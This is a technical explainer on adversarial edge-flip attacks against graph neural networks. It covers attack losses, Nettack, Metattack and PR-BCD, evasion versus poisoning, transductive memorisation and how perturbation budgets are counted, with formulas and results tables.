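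The assumption that nodes are independent is reasonable when the graph is large and the budget small, since the attacked nodes then tend to lie far apart. The assumption about how many flips each node needs is weaker, because a node with a small margin and fifty neighbours can be harder to fool than a node with a larger margin and one neighbour. Geisler and colleagues show that the same result holds in expectation if the margin and the number of flips needed are related only on average. They also report that on Cora-ML one flip was always enough for the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins, so for small budgets the assumption roughly holds for the nodes an attacker would target. In a real attack the gradient also depends on each node's degree, which the theorem leaves out.

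The simplest loss with both properties, at least for two classes, is a masked cross-entropy, which averages −ln Z_vy over only the correctly classified nodes. It worked very well when the attacker committed to flips one batch at a time, but it hardly helped in searches that give every candidate flip a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust all the weights together. In those searches, a newly misclassified node stops contributing to the gradient, but the step that keeps the total weight within Δ keeps reducing the weights of its flips. After a few rounds the node is classified correctly again, and its prediction keeps switching back and forth.

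The tanh margin avoids this because its slope for misclassified nodes is small but not zero, so the attacker pushes them a safe distance past the boundary. In the example, its derivatives are −0.96 for A, −0.01 for B and −0.05 for C. Strictly speaking, a nonzero slope violates the requirement to ignore misclassified nodes, so Geisler and colleagues relax that requirement. They require only that the loss level off as a wrong prediction becomes more confident and that it be steepest near the boundary, on both sides.

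### What the choice of loss does in practice

Geisler and colleagues attacked PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers, with a budget of 1% of its edges to see where the flips go. They used a single-layer GCN, and in their detailed runs they treated edges as directed, so that each flip affects exactly one node. With cross-entropy, a large part of the budget went to nodes with negative margins, which the model already misclassified. With the tanh margin, the flips concentrated on nodes with margins close to zero. Across several data sets, the Carlini-Wagner loss spread flips over the correctly classified nodes roughly in proportion to how common each margin was. These differences shrink on undirected graphs and with more layers, because a flip then affects both endpoints and the nodes around them.

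The choice of loss has a large effect on accuracy. On Cora-ML, a standard GCN classified 82.7% of nodes correctly before the attack. With a budget of 10% of the edges and the same gradient-based search, accuracy fell to 75.1% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 72.0% with cross-entropy and 66.2% with the tanh margin. With a simpler greedy search, accuracy fell to 73.6% with cross-entropy and 64.1% with masked cross-entropy, about twice as large a drop. The model, the graph, Φ(G) and Δ were the same in all of these runs, so a study that used only cross-entropy would have reported a noticeably more robust model.

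The tanh margin isn't always the best loss. Geisler and colleagues also tested the altered graphs on models the attack had not targeted. For one of these, which replaces the average over a node's neighbours with a kind of median, cross-entropy did slightly more damage than the tanh margin (74.5% against 75.8% accuracy). With very large budgets, a loss that puts more weight on confident nodes can also do better, probably because the attacker then has enough budget to fool them. The safest way to test a model is to try several losses and report the lowest accuracy.

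### What the attacker knows

The formulas so far assume that the attacker can evaluate the victim model f_θ and knows the classes y_v. Often neither is true. The attacker then solves

maximise Σ ℓ( f̂(G′)_v , ŷ_v ), with G′ in Φ(G),

where f̂ is a surrogate model and ŷ_v a known label or a pseudo-label, and afterwards someone counts the errors that f_θ makes on the resulting graph. A white-box attacker can use f_θ itself as f̂, while gray-box and black-box attackers have to work with an approximation.

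Nettack's attacker knows the whole graph by default but may alter only parts of it, and uses the linear surrogate to compute its changes. Zügner and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the data to assess the worst case reliably, and report that attacks still worked when the attacker saw only part of the graph. Geisler and colleagues also give the attacker the model, to measure the effect of worst-case noise and test defences properly. Ngo and colleagues prefer gray-box attacks because they consider full access often unrealistic and say that in practice neither side knows the other's model or method.

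How much a surrogate weakens the attack varies. Geisler and colleagues compared their own attack, PR-BCD, which works directly on the victim model, with SGA, which uses a simplified GCN without the ReLU as its surrogate and looks for flips only in a small part of the graph. On a citation network of about 169,000 papers, with a budget of a quarter of each target's degree, PR-BCD fooled the simplified GCN on 91% of the targets and SGA on 83%. Against an ordinary GCN, PR-BCD reached 92% and SGA only 58%. SGA's restricted search probably explains the gap on the simplified GCN, and most of the additional gap on the ordinary GCN comes from the mismatch between surrogate and victim.

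In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues found a similar pattern for undefended models. PR-BCD with a GCN surrogate was strong against GCNs but weaker than a simpler gradient attack against three other kinds of GNN. Against defended models, however, they found only marginal differences between this version and one that attacked the defended model directly. A gray-box result is therefore best read as an estimate of what one particular attacker would achieve, not as a bound on the damage from an attacker who knows more.

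### Which nodes count as targets

A local attack produces one result per node, so a study has to choose which nodes to attack before it can report a success rate. The usual 40 targets from Nettack, picked by margin and at random, contain no group chosen by degree. Ngo and colleagues use 50 targets per run, all of which the model classifies correctly on the clean graph:

- the ten with the highest degree
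- the ten with the lowest degree
- the ten with the highest margin
- the ten with the lowest margin
- ten picked at random.

They tuned every victim model before attacking it, then ran each attack three times on each of five random splits of the data. Tuning accounted for 354,501 of their 453,461 experiments.

Attack success depended heavily on the target's degree. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks fooled four undefended models on 88% of nodes with one neighbour, 65% of those with four, 50% of those with eight and 6% of those with fourteen. The decline isn't perfectly smooth, and some of the groups with many neighbours are noisy. Choosing targets by degree as well lowered measured success by 9.8 percentage points on average, by about 15 points on PubMed, and by about 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three flips. Tuning the victim model also changed the results, by 5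 points on average and in either direction.

The following results are the percentages of targets that the model misclassified on Cora, with Δ = 1 and an attack after training.

| Attack | GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND (naive baseline) | 13.20 | 6.27 |
| SGA | 26.27 | 8.40 |
| FGA | 27.87 | 6.67 |
| GOttack | 28.53 | 8.40 |
| PGD | 29.33 | 6.80 |
| Nettack | 29.60 | 6.80 |
| PR-BCD (GCN as surrogate) | 32.13 | 8.13 |

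GNNGuard is a defence that gives little or no weight to edges between nodes with dissimilar features. L¹D-RND uses neither a model nor a gradient. It tosses a coin to decide whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and deletes the edge to the one with the largest sum of its own and its neighbours' features.

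Against the GCN, optimised attacks fool two to two and a half times as many targets as the baseline. Against GNNGuard, this advantage almost disappears. In 750 attacks per entry (50 targets in 15 runs), the baseline fooled the model 47 times and the best attacks 63 times. That gap is about 2 percentage points, smaller than the standard deviations of 2.6 to 5 points. Across 45 evasion settings (three citation networks, three defended models and five budgets), the baseline was the strongest attack in 19. Part of the reason may be that defences are built to resist optimised changes. Ngo and colleagues also point to the baseline's tendency to attach the target to well-connected nodes, which distorts the averages that a GNN computes.

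If the targets include only correctly classified nodes, the attack success rate leaves out the nodes that the model already gets wrong, so it has to be read alongside accuracy on the clean graph. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, GNNGuard removed every edge. No attack fooled it on any target at any budget, because edge flips cannot change the predictions of a model that ignores all links.

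In a global attack, the target set T affects the result by changing how many flips the budget allows per target. Geisler and colleagues set Δ to a percentage of all edges. On the citation network of 169,000 papers, they attacked only the 29% of nodes that form the test set, so the same percentage allowed about four times as many flips per target as on the smaller graphs, where nearly all nodes were targets.

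## Attacks after training and attacks before it

The same edge flip can be harmless after training and damaging before it, because a model that trains on the altered graph also learns different weights. In an evasion attack, the attacker solves

maximise L_atk( f_θ(G′) ), with G′ in Φ(G) and θ = argmin L_train( f_θ(G) ).

L_atk is an attack loss such as the tanh margin, summed over the target nodes, and L_train is the loss on the labelled nodes. The weights θ depend only on the clean graph, so the attacker can compute them once and then search. In a poisoning attack, the altered graph also enters the training loss:

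maximise L_atk( f_θ(G′) ), with G′ in Φ(G) and θ = argmin L_train( f_θ(G′) ).

An attack before training is a bilevel problem because the search for the best change to the graph includes training the model on each changed graph. Finding the best single edge flip on Cora-ML by trial would take 3,946,645 training runs, one for each pair of nodes.

The toy graph shows what the attacker gains. The target v (score 0.2) and its two neighbours (score 1 each) have an average score of 0.733. Suppose the model now multiplies each average by a trainable weight w, and the only labelled node is u, a neighbour of v with no other links. The average for u is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the squared error ½(0.6w − 1)², where 1 stands for the correct class. This gives w = 0.6 and an output of 0.6 × 0.733 = 0.44 for v, which is correct.

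If an attacker links u to two nodes with the score −1 before training, the average for u becomes (1.2 − 2)/4 = −0.2. The same training step then gives w = −0.2 and an output of −0.147 for v, so the model misclassifies v even though neither link touches it. If the same two links were added after training, the output for v would stay at 0.44, and an evasion attacker would need three flips to change the prediction. More training steps would change the size of w but not its sign. With many labelled nodes, reversing a weight takes far more than two flips.

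### Why transductive learning blurs the two

In the transductive setting, the training graph already includes the unlabelled test papers, so adding a false citation to one of them before training alters the training data. Zügner and colleagues therefore consider the usual division into attacks on training data and attacks on test data a poor fit for node classification.

An evasion attack in the transductive setting changes the graph after the model has been trained on every node it will classify, but before it makes its predictions. Gosch and colleagues point out that this is strictly speaking an inductive problem, since the model has to predict on a graph it has not seen, although the only changes are the attacker's. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, accordingly regard evasion as mainly of interest for inductive learning and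 poisoning for transductive learning.

### Attacking a fixed surrogate and retraining

Nettack avoids the inner problem by training the linear surrogate once on the clean graph and keeping its weights fixed while searching for the most damaging altered graph. The attacker then trains the victim model on that graph. Earlier work on poisoning replaced the inner problem with the equations that hold at its optimum, but Zügner and colleagues rule this out for graphs because the data are discrete and the model has too many parameters.

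The procedure relies on the assumption that flips which hurt a fixed model also hurt a model trained on them. This is plausible when the attacker changes a handful of links around one target, since a few flips among thousands of links should barely change the weights. It is less plausible for a global attack with hundreds of flips. In the toy graph, the method would never find the two links at u, because they have no effect while w is fixed.

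The method's great advantage is that it needs only one more training run to turn any evasion attack into a poisoning attack. That run also tests whether the attack transfers from the surrogate to another model. Mujkanovic and colleagues still used this method for all their poisoning attacks on single nodes.

### Differentiating through training

The global attack of Zügner and Günnemann, known as Metattack, takes the model's response into account. A hyperparameter is a setting that training itself does not adjust, such as the step size. If every training step is differentiable, one can compute how the final loss depends on a hyperparameter, and Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as one. Suppose training takes T steps of gradient descent with step size α:

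θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train( f_θt(A) ).

The derivative of the attack loss with respect to A, called the meta-gradient, then has two parts:

dL_atk/dA = ∂L_atk/∂A + ∂L_atk/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dA.

The first part is the effect of a change in the graph while the weights stay the same, which is all that an evasion attack needs. The second part is the effect through the weights. To compute it, one unrolls the training run, which means following the dependence on A back through every step to the starting weights:

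dθ_(t+1)/dA = dθ_t/dA − α · d/dA [ ∇_θ L_train( f_θt(A) ) ], with dθ_0/dA = 0.

In the toy graph, let a be the weight of a new link from u to a node with the score −1. The average for u is then (1.2 − a)/(2 + a), which has slope −0.8 at a = 0, and w equals this average after one training step. The link does not reach v, so the first part of the derivative is zero and the second is 0.733 × (−0.8) = −0.587. For a new link at v itself, the second part is zero and the first is 0.6 × (−0.578) = −0.347. An attacker who differentiates through training therefore adds the link at u first, while one who keeps the weights fixed adds the link at v first.

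On a real graph, the attacker trains the surrogate for 100 steps and computes the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes. The attacker reverses the sign for pairs that are already linked, because those links can only be deleted. The attacker then makes the most promising flip that Φ(G) allows, which here includes a test on the degree distribution, and retrains the surrogate from new random weights. With a budget of 5% of the edges on Cora-ML, this takes 399 training runs. Storing the weights from every step takes memory, which limited the original attack to graphs of up to roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

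The attacker also needs a loss to maximise, and the true classes of the unlabelled nodes are unknown. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes:

- **Training labels.** The attacker maximises the training loss that remains after training, on the grounds that a model which cannot fit its labelled nodes will probably do badly elsewhere too. The converse fails, because an overfitted model has a low training loss and still makes many errors on other nodes.
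- **Predicted labels.** The attacker maximises the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using pseudo-labels from a model trained on the clean graph. The victim still trains only on the real labels.

The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on a graph altered with a budget of 5% of the edges. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
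|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First part of the gradient only | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Nettack on randomly chosen targets | – | 31.9 | – |
| Metattack, training labels | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Metattack, predicted labels | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

DICE uses the true class of every node to delete random links within classes and add random links between them. About 71% of Metattack's flips on Cora-ML also add a link between two classes, but they do much more damage than DICE's, so this pattern alone does not explain Metattack's strength. Nettack did not finish within three days on the other two data sets.

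Metattack barely works without the second part of the meta-gradient. In a separate experiment on Cora-ML, it changed 25% of the edges. Weights trained on the clean graph reached 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the altered one, so the changes had almost no effect on a model that had already finished training. Weights trained on the altered graph reached only 52%, even on the clean graph.

In the 2019 results, changing 5% of the edges on Citeseer made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the links. The attack was much weaker with smaller budgets or less information. With 1% of the edges changed on Cora-ML, the error rate was 17.0% when the attack used predicted labels and 16.2% when it used training labels, against 16.6% on the clean graph. An attacker who saw only 30% of the nodes and could change 10% of the edges raised the error rate to 21.2% on Cora-ML, compared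 with 34.5% for an attacker who saw everything, and hardly raised it on Citeseer.

Which labels work better depends on the budget. On Cora-ML, predicted labels gave more errors than training labels with a budget of 5% of the edges. With 10%, training labels gave 37.3% errors and predicted labels 34.5%.

### Alternating between graph and weights

A cheaper approach is possible if the attacker and the model's trainer use the same loss L and pull it in opposite directions. The bilevel problem then becomes

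maximise over G′ in Φ(G) the minimum over θ of L( f_θ(G′) ).

To solve this, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give each possible flip a weight between 0 and 1. They alternate between improving θ for 20 steps with the weights fixed and updating the weights for one step with θ fixed, which does not require storing a whole training run. At the end they draw random sets of flips, using the weights as probabilities, and keep the best set within the budget.

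Each step on the graph ignores how θ will change as a result. This would introduce no error if θ exactly minimised L, since ∂L/∂θ would be zero and the second part of the meta-gradient would disappear. In practice, the change in θ matters because training usually stops short of the minimum, and because the attacker's loss differs from the real training loss, which covers only the labelled nodes, while the attacker also cares about the unlabelled ones.

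On Cora, with a budget of 5% of the edges, the alternating attack produced an error rate of 30.8% on a retrained model, and Metattack produced 29.6%. On Citeseer, Metattack's error rate was slightly higher, at 39.7% against at most 39.6%. Xu and colleagues call this comparison not quite fair, because the retrained weights came from the alternating procedure and may have been poor for reasons unrelated to the attack. On a GCN with fixed weights, their single-level attack, adapted from projected gradient descent (PGD), raised the error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. Metattack's graph raised it only to 22.7%, which is expected because Metattack chooses edge flips for their effect on training.

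Mujkanovic and colleagues later reported that meta-gradient attacks, which unroll the training run, almost always do better than evasion attacks transferred to poisoning, and that the alternating method does worse than the transferred attacks. They also combined the meta-gradient with PGD's flip weights in an attack called Meta-PGD. It can revise its early choices, and it was often stronger than Metattack, which commits to one flip at a time. Metattack's original results are therefore best read as a lower bound on the damage poisoning can do.

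An attack's success also depends on details of the inner training run. Metattack became stronger when Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced Adam, a training algorithm that adapts its step sizes, with plain gradient descent. Against one defence, an attack carried over from evasion worked only if the victim started training from the same random weights as the attacker's copy. They got around this requirement by attacking several copies with different starting weights, picking one at random at each step. The formula omits this dependence on chance because it treats θ as a function of G′ alone.

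### A model that stores the clean graph

Evasion in the transductive setting has a deeper problem. As the first section described, a defender who has the clean graph, test nodes included, can store it and predict from the copy. Gosch and colleagues turn this into two propositions. Let E(f) be the number of test nodes that a model f misclassifies on the clean graph, and E_adv(f) the largest number it misclassifies on any graph in Φ(G). From any GNN f_θ, one can build a model f̃_θ that replaces whatever graph it receives with the stored one, so that f̃_θ(G′) = f_θ(G). The first proposition is then

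E(f̃_θ) = E_adv(f̃_θ) = E(f_θ).

The stored copy thus costs no accuracy, whatever the budget.

The second proposition concerns adversarial training, in which the defender looks for the weights with the smallest E_adv by training on altered graphs. Let θ* be the weights with the fewest errors on the clean graph, and assume that the attacker may also leave the graph unchanged, so that G is in Φ(G). Then for any weights θ,

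E_adv(f_θ) ≥ E(f_θ) ≥ E(f_θ*) = E_adv(f̃_θ*).

The first step holds because the worst graph in Φ(G) is at least as bad as G, the second because θ* is the best choice on G, and the third by the first proposition. Ordinary training plus a stored copy therefore solves the adversarial training problem, even though the model learns nothing about robustness.

Training can produce a similar model by accident. Earlier work on adversarial training for GNNs, including the defence of Xu and colleagues, used self-training. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts classes for the unlabelled ones, and a second model then trains on both the real and the predicted labels. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model trains on labels that the first model predicted for them from the clean graph.

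Xu and colleagues reported that their adversarial training lowered the error rate under attack on Cora from 28.0% to 22.0%. To find the source of such gains, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. Self-training accounted for most of the improvement. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust. The results were similar for other GNNs, for a smaller training budget, and on Citeseer. All eight earlier studies of adversarial training that Gosch and colleagues list used the transductive setting.

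GPRGNN, the flexible network that memorised its labels in the first section, processes each node's features separately and then learns how much weight, if any, to give to neighbours at each distance. After self-training and adversarial training on Cora, it classified 82.0% of the test nodes correctly on the clean graph. The strongest of four attacks, with a budget equal to the number of edges in the graph, lowered this to 80.6%.

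A defender cannot counter poisoning by storing the clean graph, because they have only the altered one. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that adversarial training might reinforce a poisoning attack, since it teaches the model to keep its predictions stable around the poisoned graph. By the same logic, a certificate against poisoning would have to cover the training run as well as the prediction.

### The inductive remedy

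If the test nodes arrive after training, the defender has no clean copy of them. Gosch and colleagues define the quantity to minimise as

the expected value, over new graphs H, of the maximum over H′ in Φ(H) of the errors on the new nodes.

H may be the training graph with extra nodes, a later version in which old nodes and links have also changed, or a separate graph. The expectation over H matters because no single stored graph is right for every H. In the experiments, the validation and test nodes were removed before training and added back for evaluation. Self-training is harmless here because the predicted labels belong to nodes other than the test nodes.

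On Cora-ML, with PR-BCD as the attack and a budget of 25%, the accuracy on test nodes was as follows.

| Model in the inductive setting | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.5% | 38.0% |
| GPRGNN | 83.5% | 46.6% |
| GPRGNN with self-training | 84.6% | 54.9% |
| GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training | 82.5% | 69.0% |

In the transductive setting, the accuracy of an adversarially trained GPRGNN fell only from 81.8% to 81.7% under the same attack. The two experiments differ in the training budget and in how they count the 25%, but those differences alone can't explain a loss of 13.5 points in the inductive setting and 0.1 in the transductive one. The inductive results also support adversarial training more strongly than the earlier evidence did, because it adds 14 points to what self-training achieves.

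### What a transductive evasion result can still show

A successful attack disproves robustness no matter which nodes were present during training, because one counterexample is enough. High accuracy under attack is harder to interpret, because it may come from memorization. It is more convincing if the model never trained on predicted labels for the test nodes, and least convincing if the model combined self-training with a large adversarial training budget.

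Comparisons between attacks also remain valid. If two attacks have the same budget and target the same trained GCN, the one that causes more errors has found a worse graph. The worst graph can also still be used to measure how sensitive a model is to errors in the recorded links. Comparisons between defences are riskier, because one defence may let the model memorise more than another.

Gosch and colleagues consider robustness to evasion most relevant where existing data can also change naturally, so an attacker can hide malicious changes among ordinary ones. A model that ignored every change would be useless there, because it would miss the ordinary changes too. Gosch and colleagues recommend the inductive setting for all future work on evasion in graphs.

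### Splitting the budget between training and test time

An attacker with lasting access to a graph, for example one scraped from a social media site, need not choose between the two moments. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, let the attacker alter the graph once before training and again afterwards:

maximise L_pois( f_θ(G″) ), with G′ in Φ(G),

where θ = argmin L_train( f_θ(G′) ), and G″ is the graph in Φ(G′) that maximises L_ev( f_θ(G″) ).

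The model trains on G′ and predicts on G″. L_pois and L_ev can be the same loss. In the experiments, the attacker could change 5% of the edges in total, half before and half after training, and the test set contained 10% of the nodes.

Erdogan and colleagues tried two versions, both using PR-BCD to search for perturbations. In the sequential attack, the attacker poisons the graph without planning for the second stage, which still helps because it leaves some nodes misclassified and others with smaller margins. In the joint attack, each step of the poisoning search includes a simulated evasion attack, so the attacker looks for model weights that will be easy to exploit later. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the better of the two versions in the last column. GAT, the graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

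| Model and data | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 78 | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| GCN, Cora, inductive | 75 | 42 | 68 | 30 |
| GCN, PubMed | 78 | 41 | 12 | 3 |
| GAT, Cora | 69 | 22 | 48 | 29 |

PubMed has only three classes, so random guessing would get about a third of the nodes right. A GCN with 12% or 3% accuracy is systematically wrong. Much of this is due to the small training set, which had 20 labels per class, or 60 for 19,717 papers. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that the attacker can block the flow of information from so few labelled nodes to the rest of the graph. A common defence, removing links between papers with dissimilar words before training, did not help the GCN on PubMed.

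Evasion quickly becomes less effective as the test set grows, because the attacker has to spread the flips over all test nodes. With 10% of the nodes in the test set, the budget on Cora allows about one flip per test node if each link counts once. Poisoning weakens less, especially on PubMed, because one change to the weights affects every prediction. In the inductive setting, poisoning alone does little on Cora because the test nodes and their links are missing during the attack, but it still makes the later evasion attack stronger.

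Against the GAT on Cora, the combined attack did less damage than evasion alone because it used a fixed half-and-half budget split and an imperfect search. If the attacker could divide the budget freely, the best combined attack would do at least as much damage as evasion alone, since the attacker could use the whole budget after training.

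## Budgets on edges

On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges can mean 399 or 798 changes, depending on how one counts, and neither figure limits how many changes may fall on the same node. Studies also differ on how much an attacker may change at nodes with few links, which are the majority of nodes.

### An altered graph as a set of flips

The usual measure of change is the ℓ0 distance, the number of entries that differ between two matrices:

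‖A′ − A‖₀ = number of entries (u, v) with A′_uv ≠ A_uv.

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues call the ℓ0 norm the de facto standard for attacks on links. Strictly speaking, it is not a norm, since doubling every entry of a matrix leaves the count of non-zero entries unchanged. This hardly matters for matrices of zeros and ones, because every altered entry changes by exactly 1. The ℓ0 distance between two such matrices therefore equals both the sum of absolute differences, which is the form Zügner and colleagues use, and the square of the Euclidean distance.

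One can write any altered adjacency matrix as

A′ = A + (1 − 2A) ⊙ P.

P is a symmetric matrix with a 1 for every flipped pair of nodes and a 0 everywhere else, including the diagonal. The 1 in the formula is a matrix of ones, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The factor 1 − 2A is +1 where A has a 0, so a flip adds the edge, and −1 where A has a 1, so a flip deletes it. Xu and colleagues use almost the same formula, but their factor is 0 on the diagonal, which rules out links from a node to itself.

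In the toy graph, let a and b be the neighbours of v (score 1) and w one of the other nodes (score −1). With the nodes in the order v, a, b, w, the row of v in A is (0, 1, 1, 0). To replace the link to a with a link to w, the attacker sets the row of v in P to (0, 1, 0, 1). The row of v in 1 − 2A is (1, −1, −1, 1), and its elementwise product with the row in P is (0, −1, 0, 1). Adding this to the row in A gives the new row, (0, 0, 1, 1).

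The formula expresses every budget as a limit on a sum of entries of P. It also works for entries between 0 and 1, which PGD attacks use as flip weights during their search. An existing link has weight 1 − P_uv, and a missing link has weight P_uv. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that the budget holds only on average until the attacker samples discrete edges.

### One flip changes two entries

In an undirected graph, a flip changes both A_uv and A_vu, so the ℓ0 distance between the full matrices is twice the number of flips. Papers handle this in different ways. Zügner and colleagues sum only over pairs with u < v, and Xu and colleagues list the N(N − 1)/2 possible flips in one long vector. Mujkanovic and colleagues keep the full matrices and bound their distance by 2Δ. Zügner and Günnemann print the bound as Δ and add that it is 2Δ for a symmetric graph, and their algorithm keeps flipping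 edges until the distance reaches 2Δ. Gosch and colleagues, in their study of adversarial training, also print Δ but consider only the upper half of the matrix. The formulas differ, but in all five papers Δ is the number of flips, and the condition on the edges is

Σ P_uv ≤ Δ, summed over all pairs with u < v.

When edges and features share one budget, the counting convention also determines how much of the budget an edge flip uses. If changes are counted over the full adjacency matrix, one edge flip uses as much as two feature changes. Zügner and colleagues count each pair of nodes once, so in Nettack an edge flip and a feature change use the same amount.

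Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, and 5% of them is 399, but Gosch and colleagues write that a 5% budget allows 798 changes. They do not show the calculation, but 798 is 5% of the 15,962 non-zero entries in the adjacency matrix, which has two for each edge. Their average degree of 5.68 is the same total divided by 2,810 nodes. Their general formula for the budget, however, halves the sum of the degrees and would give 399 flips if every node were a target. The 798 changes are therefore most likely matrix entries changed by 399 flips, although Gosch and colleagues also speak of 798 changed edges, which would be 10% of the graph's edges.

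A ratio such as ‖A′ − A‖₀ / ‖A‖₀ avoids the problem, because the numerator and denominator both count each edge twice. Elsewhere, confusing entries with flips can change the budget by a factor of two. When Xu and colleagues doubled the budget of their attack on Cora from 5% to 10% of the edges, the GCN's error rate rose from 27.9% to 32.7%, a difference of almost five percentage points.

### Percentages of the whole graph

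The budget for a global attack is usually a percentage of the edges that exist before the attack. Zügner and Günnemann limit the number of changes because an attack has to stay unnoticed to be effective, and they report results for 1%, 5% and 10%. Mujkanovic and colleagues allow 5% for attacks after training and 2.5% for attacks before training.

A budget set as a percentage of the edges allows more flips per node in graphs with a higher average degree. If the average degree is d, a budget of a fraction ε of the edges allows ε · d/2 flips per node. With ε = 5%, that is 0.14 on Cora-ML and 0.09 on Citeseer, but 0.68 on the blog network PolBlogs, which has 16,714 edges for 1,222 nodes and so allows nearly eight times as many flips per node as Citeseer.

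The percentage can also refer to only part of the graph. Gosch and colleagues set

Δ = ⌊ ε · Σ d_u / 2 ⌋, summed over the target nodes u in T,

where d_u is the degree of u and the brackets mean rounding down. In their inductive experiments, the targets are the 10% of nodes in the test set. On Cora-ML that is 281 nodes, and if their average degree is typical, ε = 25% allows about 199 flips. That is 2.5% of all edges, or 0.7 flips per target. When Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges of the same graph, they made about 1,995 flips, ten times as many.

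A global budget lets the attacker use every flip on the same node. Gosch and colleagues object that the budgets in earlier work often exceed the average degree by a factor of 100 or more. For Cora-ML the factor is 140 with 798 changes and 70 with 399, so the objection still holds after the correction. They also say that most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links. If so, 399 deletions can cut at least 199 nodes off from all their neighbours.

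### Budgets for a single node

When the attacker has one target, most studies use a small number of flips, and they choose it in one of four ways.

The simplest budget is a fixed number of edge changes. Dai and colleagues allowed a single deletion, which was meant to preserve the true class of nodes with few links. Ngo and colleagues also gave every target the same few flips, which makes the influence of degree visible.

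Nettack's budget is the target node's degree plus two. Zügner and colleagues chose it because they had observed that nodes with many links are harder to attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget to the degree itself, so the number of flips equals the number of links the target had.

Gosch and colleagues limit the number of edge changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down. They point out that attacks on single nodes do not go far beyond the degree, and that larger changes would often alter the node's true class. They describe the factor of one half as reasonable, without deriving it, for all their data sets except the citation network with 169,000 papers, where they use a quarter of the degree.

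The table gives the number of flips that each rule allows at one node.

| Rule | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 5 | Degree 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip for every target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| The degree | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| The degree plus two | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| 5% of the edges of Cora-ML, no local limit | 399 | 399 | 399 | 399 |

A budget equal to the target's degree and a budget of the degree plus two are almost the same for a node with 20 links, but for a node with one link the second is three times the first. With the degree plus two, an attacker can delete all of the target's original links and still add two new ones.

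The results of Zügner and colleagues show how generous this is. Before the attack, the model correctly classified 87.8% of the targets with one to five links and all of those with more than 100. After the attack, it correctly classified 0.3% and 5%, respectively. Giving well-connected nodes more flips removes nearly all of the protection that their links provide. Ngo and colleagues used fixed budgets and found that links protect a node well. Both results are correct because a budget tied to the degree measures what share of its neighbourhood a node can lose, while a fixed budget measures how many changes it can withstand.

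### The toy graph under each rule

The table shows the toy model's average for v after each combination of deletions and insertions at v. The prediction is correct as long as the average is positive.

| | No insertion | 1 insertion | 2 insertions | 3 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.733 | 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.133 |
| 1 deletion | 0.6 | 0.067 | −0.2 | −0.36 |
| 2 deletions | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

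As the earlier search showed, v is robust at budgets of one and two flips. With three flips, even the least damaging mixture (three insertions) gives −0.133.

A deletion removes a score of 1 and an insertion adds a score of −1, so either flip lowers the total by 1. After F flips the total is 2.2 − F, which first becomes negative at F = 3. The mix of insertions and deletions affects only the number of scores in the average. While the total is positive, the attacker inserts links because dividing by more scores lowers the average. Once the total is negative, the attacker prefers deletions because dividing by fewer scores makes the average more negative.

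If the budget is half of v's degree, the attacker has one flip and v is robust. If it equals the degree, the attacker has two flips and v is still barely robust. If it is the degree plus two, the attacker has four flips and can delete the links to both neighbours and add two new ones. This gives −1.8/3 = −0.6, so v is not robust.

The same holds for any number of neighbours. If v has d neighbours with score 1, the total is d + 0.2 − F, so the attacker needs d + 1 flips. Raising the budget from a node's degree to its degree plus two therefore reduces the share of robust nodes in this model from 100% to zero.

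### A limit for each node and one for the graph

An attacker with many targets and only a global budget will use it on the targets that take the fewest flips to fool. Suppose the attacker has ten flips and five targets, each with the score 0.2 and a single neighbour with the score 1. Two flips are enough to fool each target, so the attacker can make all five predictions wrong, and each target receives more flips than it had links. If the flips at each node are also limited to half its original number of links, rounded down, the budget at each target is zero and all five predictions are safe.

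To combine the two kinds of budget, one requires

Σ P_uv ≤ Δ, summed over all pairs with u < v, and Σ P_uv ≤ Δ_u, summed over v, for every node u,

where Δ_u is the local budget of u. A flip counts once towards the global budget and once towards the local budget at each of its two ends. Under the half-degree rule, a node with one link is therefore frozen. The attacker can neither delete its link nor attach it to a target. The rule also stops the attacker from linking one chosen node to hundreds of targets.

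Local budgets imply a global one. Each flip uses one unit of the local budget at two nodes, so the total number of flips is at most half the sum of the local budgets. If each node's budget is half its degree, the total is at most half the number of edges, or 3,990 flips on Cora-ML. A global budget well below 50% of the edges is still useful, because it stops the attacker from using the full local budget at every node at once.

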